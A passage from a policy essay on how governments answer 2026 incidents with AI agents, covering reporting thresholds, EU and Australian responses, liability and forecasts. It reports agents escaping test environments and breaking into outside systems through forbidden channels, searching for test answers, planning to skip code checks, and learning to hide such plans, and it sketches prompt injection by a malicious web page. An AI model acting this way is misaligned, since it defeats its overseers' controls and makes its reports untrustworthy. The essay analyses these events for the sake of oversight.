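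New York and Illinois have much shorter deadlines than California, but the definition matters more, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. California's law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
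- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

A catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

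The first three are easy to rule out. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in July, but nobody was hurt. The intruders at Hugging Face took data and credentials, but that did far less than a billion dollars of damage, and a false tip in a spam folder does even less.

The fourth is harder, and it explains why the conclusion needs the word "clearly". OpenAI's agents did get around its controls. The test was designed to measure how well they could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. Agents that can secretly pool their work and break into several companies also arguably show a greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's own talk of a warning shot would support that argument. But the company could reply that using a forbidden channel is not the same as deceiving anyone, and that a search for test answers is weak evidence of a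 danger to 50 lives. The case is weaker for the Claude incidents, because Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

The definition's high threshold makes early warning harder. Nearly every agent incident of 2026 would count as a near miss by the standard of the state laws. The definition may have looked sensible to legislators, who were worried about disasters at a time when companies large and small had complained about paperwork in other industries. The federal order on automated cars sets a far lower threshold, although it also leaves out near misses.

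Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours doesn't help when an incident falls below the reporting threshold, because the company doesn't have to report it at all. With a lower threshold, officials would have learned about the Medicare break-in by late August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, even under California's 15-day deadline.

### Europe investigates OpenAI

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that predates the incidents, requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those rules. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation is the closest thing yet to formal enforcement over an agent incident.

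OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The theft of some data and credentials arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that it isn't binding. Even so, the Commission considers that OpenAI broke the reporting rules on another occasion. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, and the company did not report it.

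Since August, the AI Office has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. These powers suit a product that is already on sale. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, so taking it off the European market would achieve nothing. Soares found legal experts divided over how far the powers reach. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, described the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market. The Commission argues that a developer's duty to manage serious risks starts with the first large training run.

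A duty may apply during training even if the strongest penalty doesn't fit. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a company can shut down the offending model and move on to another, and suggested that regulators might instead restrict internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would be a precise rule that addresses what went wrong. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient powers but lacks staff, expertise and political support.

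The AI Office is looking at one company and not its competitors, as California did with Cruise. It has also sent formal requests for information to AI providers more generally, asking how they secure their models and let outsiders test them.

### Australia plans a law

Australia has the clearest link between an incident and a planned rule. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* names the OpenAI incident as its trigger in its first sentence. Much of the review concerns the government's own conduct, including how agencies share information and when they alert their superiors. These questions arose after an email sat unread for a day and a half.

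On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes this in its headline as a decision to require reporting, but the government agreed only to consider it. The review also asked for options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents, to address who is liable when an agent acts by itself.

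Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and hopes to legislate in 2027. The recommended reporting duty has no minimum number of deaths and no billion-dollar threshold. If parliament adds neither, a company in OpenAI's position would have to report a break-in like the one in June even if no patient's records were touched. The law in California, OpenAI's home state, would still not clearly require a report.

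## What the earlier cases predict for incidents with AI agents

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or using agents internally. For these agents, the eight conditions on balance favour precise rules. For agents on sale, the result is less clear. In the table, "rule" means a condition favours a precise rule, and "ban" means it favours a broad ban.

| Condition | Agents in companies' own tests | Agents on sale |
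|---|---|---|
| A rule can name a cause that officials can check and the product can do without | Rule | Mixed |
| Many people depend on the technology and can get a hearing | Mixed | Rule |
| A legislature decides, or officials consult widely | Mixed | Mixed |
| Milder rules have not visibly failed | Rule | Rule |
| The people harmed also use the technology | Ban | Mixed |
| A competent regulator already has authority | Mixed | Mixed |
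| Officials can identify the operators | Mixed | Ban |
| No company has hidden facts | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Officials could check whether test computers stay off the internet, and most tests would still work under that rule. An agent on sale is much less useful without the internet, as a lawn dart is without its metal tip. Limiting what the agent can access is more promising. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive access to tools among the causes of incidents. An agent that summarises email, for example, doesn't need permission to delete it. Officials can check a list of permissions, but they have no instrument that measures recklessness, just as flight crews in 1973 had none that measured the loudness of their sonic boom.

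The companies that sell AI agents have a great many customers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI estimate in which about 500,000 people made up 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which implies a total of more than 700 million. Most of them probably used it as a chatbot, but the same companies make both chatbots and agents and could ask those customers for support. Only the company itself depends on a model that it is still testing, but the heads of the largest firms were given a hearing at the White House.

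It is not yet clear who will decide how to respond to incidents with AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Congress is drafting bills and Australia plans a law. But the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June without needing a new law.

Hardly any binding rules have applied to AI agents so far, so none has visibly failed. The companies' own controls have failed, and supporters of a ban could cite those failures. They could not fairly blame the White House accord for the false visa applications, because the applications came first.

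Many victims of the internal incidents resemble pedestrians more than scooter riders because they did not choose to take the risk. Hugging Face works with AI every day, but the Philadelphia police and Australia's health insurance scheme had done nothing to invite an agent in.

The European Union has an office with authority over the largest models, while no American agency has clear responsibility for agents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more with its existing powers. Companies were slow to disclose several incidents, but no authority has announced a finding that a company deliberately concealed one.

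### Who is responsible when three parties had a part

In the 2026 cases, the operator was fairly easy to identify once a company came forward, because the same company had usually built the model, run it and given it the task. With agents sold commercially, different parties fill these roles. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a developer's model, and a customer asks it for the cheapest flight. The agent finds another traveller's saved password and spends that person's vouchers. The customer asked for nothing improper, the travel company gave the agent a browser and access to accounts, and the developer trained the model that chose these actions.

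Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan (2026) explains. The travel company and the developer could therefore not use that defense, but they could still blame each other, because the law does not divide responsibility between them. Srinivasan also notes that the EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers but fits poorly when an agent does something its designers did not anticipate.

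Courts have begun to apply older law to AI. PYMNTS, a business news site, expects judges to ask whether the company or person who deployed an agent had authorised its conduct. It cites a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that the software had acted as the employers' agent, so Workday could be directly liable as well as the employers. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves.

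In both cases, a company's own product did roughly what the company had built it to do. The booking agent is a harder case. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law of agency assumes one party cleanly delegates to another, but an attacker can redirect an AI agent against the person it works for. It also describes the opposing view of the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, who argues that agents do not require fundamental legal change. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) treats the matter as a question for tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and asks whether developers and deployers should pay when an imperfect system makes a mistake they could not fully foresee.

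The law on driverless cars is a possible model. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for what the car does while it is driving itself. In a policy brief, the European think tank interface suggests learning from how the Act ties responsibility to the level of autonomy. This approach would work for the customer who only asked for a cheap flight. It works less well for dividing responsibility between the travel company and the developer, because a car switches between human and automated driving, while an agent may do part of a task under close instructions and decide how to do the rest.

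Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that liability gaps are largest for model developers. Several US senators from both parties want to close these gaps by making developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for rogue hacking and other misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### The records an investigator needs

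Whatever the law says about blame, somebody has to establish what the agent did and why. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- System factors come from how people built the agent: its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
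- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.

One incident can involve contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. If an agent reads a malicious page and sends its user's private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter for such pages is a system factor, and the agent's mistaking the page's text for instructions is a cognitive error. Each suggests a different remedy, such as blocking the site, adding the filter or retraining the model.

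The framework also lists records that can be used to test these explanations. The last column of the table is an inference about who would normally hold those records.

| Record | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including prompts, written reasoning and actions | What the agent saw, planned and did | The business running the agent, and often the developer |
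| Documents about the system, and access to it | How people trained and instructed the agent, and whether it repeats the error | The developer, and the business for its own code |
| Information about tools | What the agent could reach, and whether a tool was faulty or insecure | The business or the tool's supplier |

No single party would have all the records in the booking agent case. An investigator would need the right to demand them from several companies, and the companies would need to have kept them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain such records and hand them over on request. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute because they rely on voluntary reports and seldom include an agent's written reasoning, which may contain private information.

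An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it isn't fully reliable. During a test of one OpenAI agent, the reasoning showed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for writing such plans, and the model learned to hide them. Records of an agent's actions are therefore safer evidence than its own explanations.

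Good logs also don't help a victim who doesn't know whom to ask for them. Aviation officials solved a similar problem by requiring drones to broadcast an identifying code. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require equivalent infrastructure for agents before someone is harmed and courts have to improvise. An attacker could leave the code out, as a drone builder can, but the companies responsible for the 2026 incidents were not trying to attack anyone and would have had little reason to omit it.

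### Five predictions, and what would count against them

**Reporting duties will come before limits on what agents may do.** Fewer people oppose reporting duties because they forbid nothing, and officials need facts before they can write a narrower rule. California's reporting duty was already in force when most of the 2026 incidents became known. The United States has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes.

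New duties will probably also cover incidents in which nobody was hurt, though this is harder to predict. Existing laws usually require actual harm, so they did not cover most of what happened in 2026. Gomez and colleagues contrast such laws with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Under their scheme, a developer's loss of control over a model would trigger the highest level of alert whether or not it hurt anyone. They would also assess small incidents with a shared cause together, as EU rules for banks already require for computer failures. The Claude incidents would have counted as one larger event because they shared a faulty test setup.

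**Banks, schools and government agencies will ban agents on their own systems before legislatures ban them for everyone.** A bank can't inspect how a developer trained an agent, just as staff at a London station can't inspect a battery, and employees can still use the agent at home. China's notices to state bodies and banks fit this prediction. The American companies Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen have also limited their use of Anthropic, according to a headline on the page of Weinberg's *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, though over fears about data rather than rogue agents. The case of New York's housing authority suggests that such a ban might collapse if staff or students come to depend on agents and have nowhere else to use them. The institution would then probably settle for a list of approved products.

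**The first technical requirements will cover test isolation and permissions, not how well a model behaves.** Regulators tend to write rules about things they can check, as the FAA did with supersonic aircraft. No government has yet adopted a binding technical rule of this kind in response to the agent incidents, so this is a forecast.

**Officials will suspend a company individually if it conceals a serious incident and they have the power to suspend it.** Concealment gives them a reason to distrust that company but not its competitors. The evidence is thin, since it comes mostly from Cruise, and Arizona suspended Uber's tests without any concealment. California could withdraw a permit, but an American regulator without that power may be limited to fines or prosecution. Nothing in 2026 fits this prediction yet. The order against Anthropic in June came before the disclosures, and the European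 investigation of OpenAI has not led to a penalty.

**Broad bans are most likely for agents that are foreign-made, have few organised users or cannot be traced.** Foreign origin was enough for the United States to bar new drones, and London banned e-scooters that few people could lawfully ride. The evidence for traceability is the weakest of the three, since it did not explain the responses at Gatwick or in Paris. An agent made by a foreign company and used by few local businesses would be at greatest risk of a ban, even if it had never caused an incident, and whether officials could trace it would matter less.

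| Prediction | Does it fit the 2026 record? | What would count against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties come first | Yes, in part | Most new duties still require injury or huge losses, or several countries restrict agents without any reporting duty |
| Institutions ban agents before legislatures do | Yes, in part | A national ban on public use arrives while most large banks and schools still allow agents freely |
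| Technical rules start with isolation and permissions | Not yet tested | A government first sets a measured limit on how often a model may misbehave |
| Concealment brings a suspension of one company | Not yet tested | A regulator with the power to suspend finds concealment but only fines the company, or restricts the whole industry |
| Broad bans fall on foreign, little-used or untraceable agents | Hardly tested | A government bans popular domestic agents, or treats foreign agents just like its own |

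The two predictions that partly fit the record deserve little credit for it. One way to see why is to write down how evidence should change the odds that an explanation is right:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the explanation is right ÷ chance of the result if it is wrong)

A prediction written after the event can be made to fit whether or not the explanation behind it is right, so its success hardly changes the odds that the explanation is right. If a forecast made beforehand has an 80% chance of coming true when the explanation is right and a 40% chance when it is wrong, its success doubles those odds. The forecast about isolation and permissions could therefore be a better test than the one about reporting, which might come true even if the explanation is wrong, because reporting duties were already spreading for other reasons.

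### Where the analogy may break

A developer can release a faulty AI model to millions of people in an afternoon, whereas factories had to build and ship each faulty hoverboard. Every copy of the model has the same fault. This makes a single mistake more dangerous, but if the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also fix the mistake faster by changing or withdrawing every copy at once. Waymo can update its cars in much the same way, while New York still has to deal with old batteries one apartment at a time.

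That advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. A later ban would mostly bind law-abiding businesses, while careless or criminal users could keep using the model in private. China had a similar problem with cryptocurrency, where it could close the exchanges but could not reach coins that people held themselves. Officials could still regulate companies that offer open-weight models as a service, and banks could keep the models off their own systems. But a measure meant to stop a dangerous model from spreading has to apply before publication, and therefore before the first incident with that model, whereas most of the earlier governments could wait for an incident before acting.

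The wealth of the leading developers may matter more than their number. Paris had only three scooter companies, and they lost, but they did not write the city's standards or employ most of the people who understood scooters. AI developers come close to doing both. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the knowledge needed to judge the most advanced systems accumulates inside the companies that build them. It compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the FAA, and managers at the agency had overruled their own engineers.

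Well-organised makers can help bring about a precise rule instead of a ban, but if AI companies have this much influence, the rule may require very little of them. Barkett and colleagues would give evaluation to outsiders who don't depend on the developers for money or access and who can publish their findings. They take the NTSB, the American accident investigator, as a model.

Incidents that do little damage can also give false comfort. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode its rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters they compared because the records were so good, so the cases show how this drift happens but not how often it ends badly. Even so, officials could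 easily take the false police tip and the rejected visa forms as proof that agents do little harm.

The largest difference is that some of the harms people fear from AI could not be undone. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility separately from severity, asking in turn whether people can contain the incident, regain control, repair the systems and restore society. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers, but nobody can guarantee that every copy of stolen data has been deleted. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. A government facing that could not proceed as Japan did with crypto, where parliament tightened the rules each time thieves exposed another weakness.

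These differences limit what the older cases can predict, but comparison is still useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found that an analogy can help even when the technologies differ greatly, because it can show that a policy that succeeded with one would not work for the other. By that reasoning, the hoverboard recall is useful partly because it shows a remedy that officials could not use on a downloaded model.

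### The argument against writing new law

The predictions describe what governments are likely to do, and some scholars think they should do much less. The legal scholar Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that societies greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, hailed printing as a "divine art" before it came to see the press as a threat. He gives three reasons to resist the last step:

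1. Organised companies capture the process. They gain a great deal from rules that burden smaller rivals, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to fight over.
2. Legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it.
3. Procedure makes rules slow to change, so they outlast the facts that justified them.

Dickinson would rely mostly on general law that already covers fraud, broken contracts, injury and crime, and would keep any legal changes "rare, modest, and general". He cites a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to verify users' ages. Two small networks were affected: Bluesky left the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

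He argues against precise rules as well as bans, so he could object to the hoverboard standard as much as to the closure of Graubünden's roads. Several of the earlier cases support him. The FAA's supersonic ban has stayed in force for more than half a century, and California's definition of a critical safety incident, written for catastrophes, did not cover most of the incidents that followed.

The Trump administration has moved some way towards his position. Stanciuc reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents. General law is also slow. Mt. Gox's customers waited ten years to get any bitcoin back, and by then Japan's exchange law had protected the customers of other companies. A lawsuit also needs a victim who has noticed the harm, a defendant with enough money to pay and a loss that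 money can repair. In the Medicare break-in, no victim noticed the harm for almost three months.

Amodei accepts liability but does not rely on it as Dickinson does. In a passage from his November essay, quoted by the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he wants regulation "in addition to" existing liability, and that obeying the regulation should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. A company that risks a harm far larger than its own value can't pay for all of it, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it careful enough.

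Dickinson could reply that this describes a possible catastrophe, while courts have handled the actual cases quite well so far. That is a good argument for cases like a leaked database or a booking agent that spends someone's vouchers, where judges can work out the loss and improve the law case by case. It is much weaker for a harm that would leave no second case to learn from. Dickinson also thinks slow legislatures should avoid detailed rules because they will soon be out of date, whereas Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, fears that the same slowness will leave governments with no answer at all when they need one.

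### The argument for slowing everyone down

On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic had made a similar call in early June, and in late July Sam Altman of OpenAI said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace of automated AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

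Amodei wants the AI industry to slow down because it might give researchers an extra year or two to work on making models safe before they become critically dangerous. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) describes his proposal that companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices with access like an employee's. Under his plan, the US government might also waive competition law so that rivals could agree on safety standards. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, so that companies there did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

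He wants AI development to slow down, but in November he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His outline for legislation that month included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build ever more capable successors. Whether this is a precise rule depends on where the limit falls. Britain's 20 mph limit left the car useful, while the FAA's Mach 1 limit ruled out supersonic travel over land. A limit on self-improvement could likewise leave today's models on sale but prohibit the main thing a laboratory hopes to do next.

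An industry-wide restriction would also cover careful companies along with careless ones. That usually counts against a measure, but here it is the purpose. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Suspending one company can't solve that problem, because its competitors keep going. Scooter companies were in no comparable race, since Lime's obeying the rules did not make pavements more dangerous, even if its rivals broke them.

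The best criticism of the September plan came from Karpf, who thought Amodei was sincere but that his proposals all suited Anthropic. They would make the rest of the industry adopt practices Anthropic already had, and Anthropic could revise them when they got in its way. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf answered that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expected evaluators to soon apply for jobs at the company if they earned a fraction of what its staff did, and to depend on the industry's money if they earned as much. He thought the arrangement would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

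Karpf and Dickinson both fear industry capture, but Karpf wants public officials with real power over the companies, while Dickinson wants fewer regulations for the companies to shape. Events since September lend some support to Karpf's view. The White House accord was a voluntary agreement that included outside auditors, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving it legal force.

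In his November essay, Amodei answers part of the criticism by asking for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants states to stay free to go further in most areas, which a company trying to weaken regulation would not usually request. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the outline but considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. He thinks a company that stays in the lead to set an example also makes everyone else go faster.

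China may be the hardest part of the plan. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls meant to preserve an American advantage. Hatz's review describes a similar attempt in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, in one scholar's account because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came only after both countries had become vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limits. An incident hotline would require much less of either government than a common speed limit, under which each would have to believe that the other was complying. Inspectors would find compliance harder to check than at a reactor, because a company can train a model in an ordinary data centre.
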